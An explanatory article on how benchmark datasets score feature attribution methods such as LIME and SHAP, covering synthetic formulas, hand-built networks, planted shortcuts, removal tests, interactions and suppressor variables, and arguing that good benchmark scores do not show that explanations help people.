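# Benchmark datasets for feature importance, and why they do not measure whether explanations help people

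## What is a feature attribution, and what would it mean to evaluate one?

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past data. Its inputs are called features, and its output is a prediction. For instance, a model of flight delays might take in the weather, the airport and the delay on the aircraft's previous leg, and predict how many minutes late the next take-off will be. Accurate models often combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why the model predicted a forty-minute delay for a particular flight. Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that give people information about why an AI model produced an output.

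A feature attribution explains one prediction by giving each feature a number for its contribution. These numbers estimate feature importance. For the delayed flight, an attribution might be +25 minutes for the late incoming aircraft, +12 for a storm and −5 for a quiet hour at the airport, on top of an average delay of 8. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with XAI methods, and 70.6% of them reported using feature attribution, more than any other class of method. Between them they named 16 different techniques.

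Different attribution techniques can give different numbers for the same prediction, so researchers score the techniques on benchmark datasets, which are fixed sets of data, often with reference answers. Researchers disagree about how much a good score matters to the person who receives the explanation.

### How LIME and SHAP produce their numbers

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of the case being explained, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the model on every copy, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the results, usually with a cap on the number of features. The coefficients of that linear model are the attribution. In the paper's example, a model predicts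 that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The method relies on even a very curved function being roughly straight close to a single point. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin concede that a linear fit may not be faithful to the model where it curves sharply even close to the case.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. SHAP starts with the model's average output, when no features are known, then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. The order usually matters, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Lundberg and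 Lee illustrate this with a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, starting from a baseline of neither symptom, revealing the fever first adds 5 and then revealing the cough subtracts 3. Reversing the order swaps these contributions. Each symptom's average contribution is therefore (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two contributions add up to the score of 2. The number of feature combinations doubles with every extra feature, so SHAP software has to approximate the average for most large models.

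Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other existing methods share one additive form, which SHAP also has:

g(z) = φ0 + Σ φj zj

Here zj is 1 if feature j is present and 0 if it is absent, φj is the contribution of feature j, and φ0 is a base value, the output when every feature is absent. The methods differ in how they compute the φj.

### Local accuracy checks the total and not the split

Local accuracy means that the attributions for one prediction, plus the base value, add up to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee treat it as a condition that a method either meets or fails. Others measure it by degree. In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025) describe it as how closely the sum approaches the prediction, and note a continuing debate over whether it is an adequate measure of quality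 by itself.

For example, the linear model f = 3x1 + x2 outputs 4 for the case x = (1, 1). If "absent" means that a feature takes the value 0, the base value is 0. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 3 whatever x2 is, and setting x2 to 0 lowers it by 1. The attribution is therefore (3, 1), and SHAP gives the same result with these baselines.

The attribution (1, 3) also sums to 4, so its local accuracy is perfect, but it puts the two features in the wrong order. The attributions (2, 2) and (100, −96) sum to 4 and split the credit wrongly too. Catching the mistake requires changing the features separately. When x1 is absent and x2 is present, the model returns 1, but the additive form with the attribution (1, 3) gives 3.

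Methods that people use can have a similar problem. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out that Saabas values, which come from an older technique for decision trees, always sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Yet they violate a condition that Lundberg and Lee call consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, regardless of the other inputs, that feature's attribution should not go down. Lundberg and Lee proved that local accuracy, when combined with consistency and a requirement that absent features get zero, leaves only one possible attribution once "absent" has been defined.

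Ahmed, Barua and colleagues (2023), in *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush*, trained a model with 42 features to predict take-off delays in Europe and applied SHAP and LIME to about 158,000 test flights. SHAP's totals differed from the model's predictions by an average of 0.0000033 minutes, and LIME's by 8.62 minutes. The researchers also compared each method's ranking of the features with a reference ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. SHAP scored 0.806 and LIME 0.819. The two methods therefore differed greatly in local accuracy but very little in how well their rankings matched the reference. This result is suggestive, but I would not rely on it too heavily.

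The reference ranking came from a second model, which predicts a delay from the three most similar past flights. Ahmed and colleagues doubted whether the ranking was a valid benchmark. On the 67,495 flights with the most accurate predictions, SHAP scored higher, 0.817 to 0.773.

### Correct, plausible, useful

An attribution can be evaluated on whether it is correct, whether it looks plausible, and whether it helps people do something. It can do well on one of these and badly on another.

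Correctness, which many papers call faithfulness or fidelity, is how well an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. The same output can have more than one correct attribution, depending on the baseline input it is compared with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of f = x1x2 at (1, 1). Against a baseline of (0, 0), the two features share the credit equally, so the attribution is (1/2, 1/2). Against a baseline of (1, 0), only x2 has changed, so the attribution is (0, 1). In larger models, nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests with differing assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem for language models.

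Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people think the reasons should be, whether or not the model used them. Lundberg and Lee measured plausibility in a user study that asked people to divide the credit for outputs such as the sickness score. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested. This is evidence that SHAP matches human intuition about sharing credit in simple cases where people know the rule, but the participants did not use explanations to accomplish anything.

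A correct explanation may be valuable because it is implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. An attribution that highlighted the animal's face would have looked sensible but been false. When 27 graduate students saw the real attributions, the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The same students answered both times, about the same images, so a second look may account for some of the change. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful is more worrying. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who sees such an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

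Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a given person's performance on a given task, compared with having no explanation. An explanation can be useful without being correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with which words drove the output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that user performance does not measure faithfulness. Conversely, Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that a correct explanation may be too coarse to give anyone insight.

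Researchers do not always keep these apart. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish fidelity from "persuasibility", which they define as usefulness to human users but measure by satisfaction or ease of comprehension. A person can be satisfied with an explanation and understand it fully without making better decisions.

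### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the standard way to classify tests of explanations, which is by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

Functional evaluation uses a computer, rather than people, to score an explanation against a formal criterion that stands in for quality, such as how few features the explanation contains or how well it matches a reference answer. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained models that used at most ten features per case and checked how many of those features LIME recovered. LIME found over 90% of them. Such tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the criterion, but also allow them for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

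In human-grounded evaluation, people, often without special expertise, do a simplified version of the real task. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In another design, they see an input, an explanation and an output, and work out what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Experimenters can also show people two explanations and ask which is better. This last design measures something close to plausibility, so a study can involve people without measuring whether explanations are useful.

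Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, or part of it. For example, doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanations, or students get hints on their homework and later take a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people would have helped. These studies need experts' time and careful design, but they test how well the system does what it was built for.

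They recommend choosing the level of evaluation that matches the claim. A researcher who claims to have optimised a formal criterion can report that criterion, but one who claims to help doctors should run the test with doctors or use a closely related human experiment. Machine learning researchers mostly test explanations without people. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The classification is rough (it agreed with a manual check on 88% of 25 sampled answers), and it leaves out human-computer interaction venues, where they note that user studies are more common.

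### The claim about benchmarks

In their flight-delay paper, Ahmed and colleagues say that benchmark datasets are a valid way to evaluate feature importance or local accuracy. Researchers can, for example, generate synthetic data whose structure they know in advance, as in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), and compare each method's numbers with reference values. Ahmed and colleagues advise against using benchmark datasets to evaluate explanations meant for users, because such explanations are specific to the user, the context and the application. For this they cite Yang and colleagues, who think it impractical to judge explanations for different users and scenarios against one common set of right answers.

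The two halves can be challenged separately. The positive half is doubtful if the reference answers are unreliable, and Sarpong and Commey maintain that there is no ground-truth attribution to measure against. The negative half would matter much less in practice if methods with better benchmark scores usually helped people more. For f = 3x1 + x2, a benchmark can mark (3, 1) as right and (1, 3) as wrong, but according to Ahmed and colleagues, it cannot establish whether someone who receives (3, 1) is better off.

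## How does a benchmark dataset supply a right answer for feature importance?

Ordinary datasets contain right answers for predictions but not for attributions. A flight record lists the weather, the airport and the delay that followed, so anyone can check a predicted delay against the real one. It has no column for how many minutes a storm added to the model's prediction. A pilot could not supply that number either, because the model may use the features in ways that no pilot would.

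Benchmark builders create cases where they can work out the correct attribution themselves. They generate data from a formula they chose, set a model's weights by hand, or alter real data so that a model has to rely on a feature they planted. Other tests need no reference answer and measure how removing features affects the model.

### Data from a known formula

In the simplest design, a researcher picks a formula such as y = 3x1 + x2, adds a third feature x3 that the formula doesn't use, fills thousands of rows with random numbers and trains a model on them. If the model has learned the formula, the true attribution for the case (1, 1, 1), with zero as the baseline, is (3, 1, 0).

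A computer can then score any method against this answer, but the choice of score can decide which method wins, even when everyone agrees on the right answer. Suppose method A returns (1, 3, 0) and method B returns (2.5, 1, 0.5). Both sum to 4, so both have perfect local accuracy. A is wrong by 2, 2 and 0, a mean absolute error of 1.33. B is wrong by 0.5, 0 and 0.5, a mean absolute error of 0.33, and it also puts the features in the right order. But some benchmarks score the share of credit that goes to irrelevant features. A gives x3 no credit, while B gives it 0.5 out of 4, or 12.5%, so A wins on that score.

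*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* introduced XAI-Bench, a library that applies this design to tables of numbers. Users choose how strongly the features correlate and whether the formula is a weighted sum, a step function or a curve, then train an ordinary model on the resulting data. Because they know the exact distribution of the data, they can calculate the model's expected output when only some of the features are known, whereas with real data they could only estimate it. For tables with few features, they can then compute the model's exact Shapley values, the averages that SHAP approximates, and check SHAP against them.

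In one test with a neural network and moderately correlated features, SHAP's attributions had a correlation of 0.81 with the exact values, and LIME's had 0.71. SHAPR, a variant of SHAP designed for correlated features, reached 0.93. A method called breakDown scored −0.13, no better than random numbers, but it ranked first on another of the library's scores, which tracks how the output changes as features are added in order of importance. When the correlation between features rose to 0.99, LIME's score on a test of faithfulness fell by as much as 90%.

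The library can also generate data that resemble a real dataset. Its creators measured the correlations among 11 properties of real wines, generated artificial wines whose properties had the same correlations, and rated them with a model built from the real ratings. Someone with a particular application can therefore run the tests on data that resemble their own.

For images, the reference answer is usually a set of pixels. For *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) generated 40,000 small grey images for each of several tasks, with T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. In the easiest task, images in one class have a T near the top left, and images in the other have an L near the bottom right. The pixels at both positions count as important, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each either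 lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two shapes match in brightness, so neither shape alone predicts it.

Clark and colleagues scored 16 attribution methods by how well they assigned credit to the shapes, and compared them with simple image filters that have no access to the model. No method was best in every test. When the background noise was smooth, an edge-detection filter beat nearly all the attribution methods on the XOR task and on a task in which the shapes moved and turned. The filter can find the right pixels from the image alone, because the shapes have edges and smooth noise has few. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a method has picked up anything about the model.

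When noise is smooth, a background pixel that varies with the noise on top of a shape can help a model subtract that noise. Clark and colleagues count importance assigned to such pixels as an error because the pixels have no statistical connection with the class, even though a model may use them.

### Taking the answer from the model

A formula describes the data, and a trained model may have learned something else. One remedy is to measure the reference answer on the trained model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, start from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures that Hesse and colleagues published in 2023. Each bird consists of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail, and the combination of parts determines its class. To find out how much the beak mattered to a prediction, a computer deletes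 the beak, restores the background behind it and records how far the model's output falls:

importance of a part = f(whole bird) − f(bird without that part)

Deleting an object from a photograph leaves a patch unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may change for that reason alone. FunnyBirds avoids this because its training pictures include birds with missing parts. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to other kinds of data. They reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes and turned each outline into a time series by measuring its distance from the bird's centre, point by point. They also built a table with three features, where a feature's importance is the change in the model's output when that feature drops by a hundredth of its range. They argue that these reference answers remain valid even for an inaccurate model, because they describe what that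 model does.

Another remedy is to skip training. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network computes exactly the formula they intended. The name comes from software unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time. One network adds up weighted features. In another, some features cancel others, as when a patient's normal temperature is no longer reassuring because the patient recently took a drug against fever. In a third, one feature switches the weight of another, so that salary might count for more in an old client's credit score than in a young one's. The researchers usually get the reference attribution by setting a feature to zero and recording the change in the output.

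Lee and colleagues contrast this with OpenXAI, a popular toolkit from 2022. OpenXAI can generate artificial data with reference attributions that are correct for the most accurate possible model. Lee and colleagues point out that these attributions are not guaranteed to be correct for the imperfect model that training produces. OpenXAI also tests methods on models trained with real data, where nobody has a true attribution to compare the methods' output with.

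Hand-set weights remove that uncertainty, but few real models look like these networks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and supply trained versions of most of the networks for comparison.

### Planting a feature in real data

Researchers can use real photographs and text and still know what the model relies on. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) considers cases such as a cancer detector trained on X-rays from two hospitals, one of which stamps its images with the time. If that hospital treats more cancer patients, the detector may learn to look for the stamp. Developers hope that attributions will reveal such shortcuts, so Zhou and colleagues created some on purpose to test whether they did.

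One benchmark uses photographs of two bird species that are easy to confuse, with the labels replaced by random ones so that the bird no longer predicts the label. Every image with a positive label is then altered, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region, and a model is trained on the images. A model that ignores the alteration can only guess, so it will be right about half the time. If a model is right more than 95% of the time, it must be using the alteration, and a correct explanation should assign nearly all of the importance to the altered region.

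The random labels are essential. In an earlier benchmark, other researchers gave dogs and birds different backgrounds and assumed that an accurate model must be using the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on those images and found that it could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so the background was not guaranteed to be the right answer.

Of the 100 models they trained on altered bird photographs, 70 passed 95% accuracy. SHAP did best of the five methods they tested on these models, placing an average of 69% of its credit in the altered region. That region covered an average of 40% of the image, so randomly scattered credit would have scored about 40%. The methods often found a watermark when it was present but were worse at showing that its absence had led to a negative prediction. Less visible alterations were no easier to find, though developers would need the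 most help with those.

The same design works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The models learned this pattern and were over 97% accurate. Many researchers treat a language model's attention weights, which control how much each word feeds into the next stage of the computation, as a measure of importance. But the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention, so attention weights failed the test. The test was passable, since models that first select a few words and then predict from those words alone picked out the articles almost perfectly in most settings.

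### Removal tests, which need no right answer

Unlike the methods so far, which require control over the data or the model, removal tests can run on any dataset. In a deletion test, a computer removes features from a case in order of attribution, starting with the highest, and records how the model's output changes. Removing a feature usually means replacing it with a neutral value, such as its average. If the attribution is right, the output should change a lot at the start and little at the end.

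Zhou and colleagues give a simple case in which the deletion test goes wrong. A model outputs 1 if x1 or x2 is present, and both are present. Deleting x1 changes nothing, because x2 is still there, so x1 looks useless. If x2 had been deleted first, x2 would have looked useless. Deletion also produces strange inputs, such as photographs with grey holes, and a model's output on them may have little to do with how important the deleted part was.

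ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, deals with the strange inputs by training a new model after each removal. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, applied it to two real datasets, one on personal income and one on credit card defaults, as follows:

1. Compute attributions for the training cases and average them to rank the features.
2. Replace the top 5% of features with their averages, in both the training and the test data.
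3. Train a new model from scratch and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with the top 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%.

A better ranking should make accuracy fall faster as the top-ranked features are removed. On the income data, the original model was 81.5% accurate. Averaged over removals from 0 to 50% of the features, accuracy was between 78.8% and 80.1% for all five methods Katakam compared, so the test barely separated them. For four of the methods, removing the top 5 to 10% of the features raised accuracy slightly, to about 82%. Katakam's explanation is that the retrained model could switch to other features that carried the same information.

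This points to a deeper problem with retraining, which Zhou and colleagues also raise. Suppose the original model uses only x1, and a new model trained without x1 does equally well using x2. ROAR would then penalize an attribution that correctly gave x1 all the credit, because it measures whether a model can perform well without a feature rather than whether the original model used it. ROAR also evaluates one ranking for the whole dataset, while a person who has been refused a loan wants to know about a single prediction.

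### A full benchmark for flight delays

Islam and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a benchmark for flight delays. They began with 7.6 million records of flights in Europe from May to October 2019, each with 42 features. Airlines and air traffic authorities often cannot share such records, so one aim was to create artificial data that anyone could use.

They first grouped the flights into clusters of similar flights. Three standard techniques for choosing the number of clusters gave three different answers, so they chose six clusters, whose average delays were clearly separate. They then took 300 flights from each cluster and made 100 copies of each, which gave 180,000 artificial flights. In each copy, they made small random changes to the numerical features, left categories such as the airport unchanged, and assigned a random delay from within the cluster's range. The artificial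 flights' numerical features had distributions close to the original ones, with an average divergence of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

These data come with no formula that gives the correct attributions, so Islam and colleagues needed another source for the reference answer. They used a program called XGBoost to train a model made of many decision trees, then built a second model to imitate it. The second model predicts a flight's delay by averaging the delays of the three most similar flights, a form of case-based reasoning. When it compares flights, it weights each feature by the importance XGBoost assigns to that feature across the whole dataset. The two models' predictions never differed by more than 1.22 minutes.

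The second model's prediction is then divided among the features in proportion to each feature's value times its weight:

φj = γ xj wj, where γ = prediction / Σ xj wj

For example, if the predicted delay is 20 minutes and two features have values 2 and 1 and weights 0.3 and 0.4, the products are 0.6 and 0.4. These sum to 1, so γ is 20 and the attributions are 12 and 8 minutes. The attributions always sum to the prediction. But they depend on XGBoost's estimate of which features matter and use the same weights for every flight, so they are a plausible baseline, not a known answer.

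Islam and colleagues compared SHAP's and LIME's feature rankings with this baseline. Average agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.852 for SHAP and 0.844 for LIME, a gap much smaller than the variation from flight to flight. The difference was clearer in the overall rankings, where SHAP had the same top five features as the baseline in a different order, while LIME's top five included only three of them.

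Islam and colleagues next compared the methods' stability. If a feature hardly varies within a cluster, its attributions should hardly vary either. The spread of each feature matched the spread of its attributions better for SHAP than for LIME. The baseline matched best, but this is weak evidence in its favour, because its attributions are the feature values multiplied by fixed weights and a scaling factor.

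The last comparison by Islam and colleagues did not depend on the baseline. They multiplied the values of high-ranked and low-ranked features by two to six and recorded how much XGBoost's prediction changed. Over all flights, SHAP's top five features changed the prediction by 27.0% on average and its bottom five by 16.0%. For LIME the figures were 20.8% and 18.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But within individual clusters, LIME separated important from unimportant features almost as well as SHAP, and in one of the six clusters it did better (a difference of 10.1 points, against 7.4 for SHAP).

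Islam and colleagues conclude that SHAP is better than LIME for this kind of task. Their evidence supports this for ranking features across all flights, but much less for explaining a single flight, which LIME was designed to do. They used one dataset and did not test the explanations with users. They describe explanations as specific to the user, the application and the domain, and see tests like theirs as a step to complete before involving experts.

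### Interactions are where methods come apart

Most methods do well when the effects of the features simply add up. They begin to fail, and to disagree with each other, when the effect of one feature depends on another. Katakam tested this with three artificial tasks, each with 20 features, only five or six of which matter. In the linear task, the score for each class is a weighted sum. The curved task mostly uses squares, sines and cosines, and the interaction task uses products such as x0x1. The table gives the results for four methods. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the model's output along a path from a baseline to the case being explained. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, filters noise out of such slopes. Rank agreement is 1 if a method puts all the features in the right order.

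| Method | Rank agreement: linear | Curved | Interaction | Credit on irrelevant features: linear | Curved | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 6.6% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 16.0% | 40.9% | 49.6% |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 17.2% | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 24.5% | 45.3% | 52.6% |

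In the interaction task, 14 of the 20 features are irrelevant, so a method that spread its credit evenly would give 70% of it to irrelevant features. LIME gave them 62.9%, which is only a little better. This makes sense because a straight-line fit cannot represent a product. Some of the general decline may come from the models rather than the methods, since accuracy fell from 92% on the linear task to 84% on the interaction task. Katakam scored only the cases the model classified correctly, but a model can get a case right without learning the formula. The winning margin of AGOP-IxG also calls for some caution, because AGOP-IxG multiplies slopes by feature values, as does the reference answer for the harder tasks.

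Lee and colleagues built their networks by hand, which avoids the problem of imperfect learning. Their results show a similar pattern. Nearly every method had zero error on weighted sums. On the network where one feature switches the weight of another, LIME and two versions of SHAP made errors, while three slope-based methods made none. But the reference answer gives all the credit to the feature whose weight changes and none to the switch. If the switch raises the weight from 1 to 3 and the other feature equals 1, the reference is 3 for that feature and 0 for the switch. Exact Shapley values would be 2 and 1, which also sum to 3, but the benchmark would count them as wrong.

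On the network with cancelling features, the order reversed. The slope-based methods had an error of 0.175, against 0.055 for the better version of SHAP. When one feature cancels another, the slope of the network's output is zero, so a method that depends on slopes gives neither feature any credit. The other version of SHAP, KernelSHAP, which fits a linear model as LIME does, had the largest error, 0.470.

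Scores also depend on the kind of data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues scored nine methods by how closely their attributions overlapped with the reference, where 1 is perfect. No method exceeded 0.38 on the silhouettes. On the time series, RISE, a method that hides random stretches of the input, scored highest, at 0.522. KernelSHAP scored 0.007, perhaps because it treated each of up to 1,251 time points as a separate feature. On the table with three features, the plain slope of the model's output scored 0.98 and LIME scored 0.56. That test probably favors the slope method, because the reference is the effect of a very small step in each feature, which is almost a slope itself.

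### What a failed test can establish

Researchers disagree about how to define an attribution, but some attributions are wrong under any reasonable definition. Zhou and colleagues observe that LIME and SHAP define importance differently, but that either would be plainly bad if it highlighted features the model ignores completely. A benchmark can detect this kind of failure without settling which definition is right.

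Lee and colleagues used a benchmark to find a fault in Captum, a widely used software library. One of their networks has features that add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the probabilities that the network outputs. A correct attribution therefore assigns them zero importance. Most methods passed this test, but DeepLIFT, a well-known slope-based method, had an average error of 62.9 because Captum applied a normalisation step in a different place from the one DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended. Moving the step to the recommended place reduced the error to zero. A user study would probably not have found this fault, because participants cannot know that a highlighted feature has no effect.

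These benchmarks also take little computing time, and anyone can repeat them exactly. Katakam needed about a minute to train each artificial model and at most about half a minute per method to compute the attributions for a test set. The ROAR experiment required far more computation, with 200 rounds of retraining, but still took only about seven hours on one graphics processor. This speed matters because the usual alternative is no test at all. Islam and colleagues cite a review by Mainali and Weber, which found that 81% of papers describing a machine learning application as explainable did not measure the quality of the explanations.

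The people who build these benchmarks generally claim no more than this. Lee and colleagues describe theirs as a technical evaluation and leave it to user studies to test whether people understand the explanations. The XAI-Bench paper describes human trials as the only foolproof way to evaluate an explanation method, and offers its library as a quick way to find faults before those trials begin.

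## Do the benchmarks measure even feature importance reliably?

The usual ways of calculating a benchmark's reference answer agree for f = 3x1 + x2 at (1, 1), but they give different numbers for many other models, even when the model's formula is known and the calculations are correct.

### One formula, several right answers

A model that multiplies two features, f = x1x2, outputs 6 when x1 = 2 and x2 = 3. If "absent" means zero, the base value is 0.

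Shapley values give each feature 3. The feature added first contributes nothing, because the other is still zero, and the feature added second contributes 6. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so its average contribution is 3.

Removing x1 alone lowers the output from 6 to 0, and so does removing x2 alone, so removal gives each feature an importance of 6. These can correctly sum to 12 because removal measures how much the output falls without a feature, while Shapley values divide the output among the features. But a benchmark that takes its reference amounts from removal, as FunnyBirds does, would mark the exact Shapley values as half the size they should be.

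Other conventions change the ranking as well as the amounts:

| Convention | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Removing one feature, baseline (0, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| Slope of the output at (2, 3) | 3 | 2 |
| Shapley values, baseline (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |

The features are equally important under two of these conventions, x1 is more important under a third, and x2 is more important under the fourth. Sarpong and Commey argue that which of two conflicting attributions counts as correct usually depends on which assumptions one prefers.

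The choice can matter to someone who has been refused a loan. US lenders must tell such applicants the principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley values to select them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes an applicant with a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit. Together these raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant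 no reason to check it.

Removing one factor at a time would catch this, but as Zhou and colleagues pointed out, if either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty, this method assigns no importance to either.

### A feature can matter to the model and not to the outcome

In the product example, people disagree about how to divide credit between two features that both matter. They can also disagree about whether a feature matters at all.

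Suppose a model has to recover a signal z, which is either 1 or −1. One sensor records the signal plus noise, x1 = z + η, and another records the noise alone, x2 = η. The model f = x1 − x2 cancels the noise and recovers z exactly. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable, because it has no association with the target but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature.

If z = −1 and η = 2, the sensors read 1 and 2, and the model correctly outputs −1. A person who saw only x1 would probably guess that z is 1, since the reading is positive, so x2 is needed to get the right answer. Measured from a baseline of zero, the contributions are 1 and −2, so x2 gets twice as much credit as x1, even though a person who saw only x2 could guess z no better than chance.

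No attribution can pass both a benchmark about the model and a benchmark about the data here, because they require different values for x2. The model benchmark requires −2, since setting x2 to zero changes the output by that amount, while the data benchmark requires 0, since x2 is unrelated to z.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses the data definition, under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. The paper derives formulas for what popular methods return on a more general version of this problem, in which the noise in the two features is correlated to some degree. SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and plain slopes all give the suppressor some importance whenever there is any correlation. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't fix this, because the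 suppressor's weight can be more than double the informative feature's.

Four of the approaches they studied give the suppressor a score of exactly zero, and all four use both the model and the correlations in the data. One of them, Pattern, scores a feature by how its values vary with the model's output. In the sensor example the output is z, and x2 does not vary with z, so x2 scores zero.

Removal tests don't settle whether x2 should count as important, because they only measure whether the model relies on it. Deleting x2 makes the predictions worse, so a removal test rewards a method for highlighting it. XAI-TRIS, by contrast, counts importance assigned to noise-cancelling background pixels as an error.

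Suppressors can occur in practice. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age, the suppressor, to judge whether a reading is high for that patient. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that various methods assign importance to suppressors, but it acknowledges that the size of the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

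### The call for formal definitions

Haufe and colleagues attribute the problem to the order in which researchers work. Someone invents an algorithm, applies it to a few datasets and then suggests uses for it, without defining what question its output can be used to answer. They point out that the paper introducing LIME never defines which features would be correct to highlight, so the algorithm itself serves as the definition of importance.

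They propose that researchers first find out what the people who need the information want to know, then turn that into a formal requirement and design a method to meet it. The researchers would then check the method by mathematical analysis and on data with known answers. Last, they would improve properties such as robustness.

Different people would have different requirements. A regulator may want to know whether a hiring model treats women unfairly, a doctor whether a diagnosis rests on a feature with no biological relevance, and a developer which features the model doesn't need. Haufe and colleagues say that no current method can answer all three questions.

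Suppose the hiring model gives some weight to an applicant's sex. It may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be subtracting the effect of sex from a biased test score, as f = x1 − x2 subtracts noise in the sensor example. An attribution can give sex the same number in both cases, though a regulator would object to the first model and might welcome the second. In the sensor example, the output is statistically independent of x2 even though x2 has a weight of −1, so it is unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

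Haufe and colleagues go further and argue that attributions must satisfy the data definition to be suitable for diagnosing models, making scientific discoveries or choosing what to change in the world. This is convincing for discovery, because a scientist who took x2 for a cause or a symptom of z would be wrong, and changing x2 would not affect z. It is less convincing for diagnosing models, because a developer who read "x2 has zero importance" and unplugged the second sensor would ruin the predictions. Haufe and colleagues list finding the features a model actually uses as a legitimate need, so the data definition cannot be the only definition. They concede that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what people wanted to know, and recommend that experts from several disciplines agree on the definition.

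### The trained model may use a different feature

Even with an agreed definition, the reference answer may describe a model other than the one under test. Suppose the true formula is y = 3x1 and the dataset has a second column, x2, that always equals x1. Three models fit these data perfectly:

- f = 3x1, with the attribution (3, 0) at (1, 1)
- f = 3x2, with the attribution (0, 3)
- f = 1.5x1 + 1.5x2, with the attribution (1.5, 1.5)

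A benchmark that takes its answer from the formula counts only (3, 0) as correct. If training happened to produce 3x2, a method that described the model correctly would score zero. Checking the model's accuracy doesn't help, because all three models are perfectly accurate. Real features are rarely exact copies, but many are similar enough that a model can use one in place of another.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) finds this mistake especially common with images, where researchers often approve an explanation for highlighting the "correct" region whether or not the model used it.

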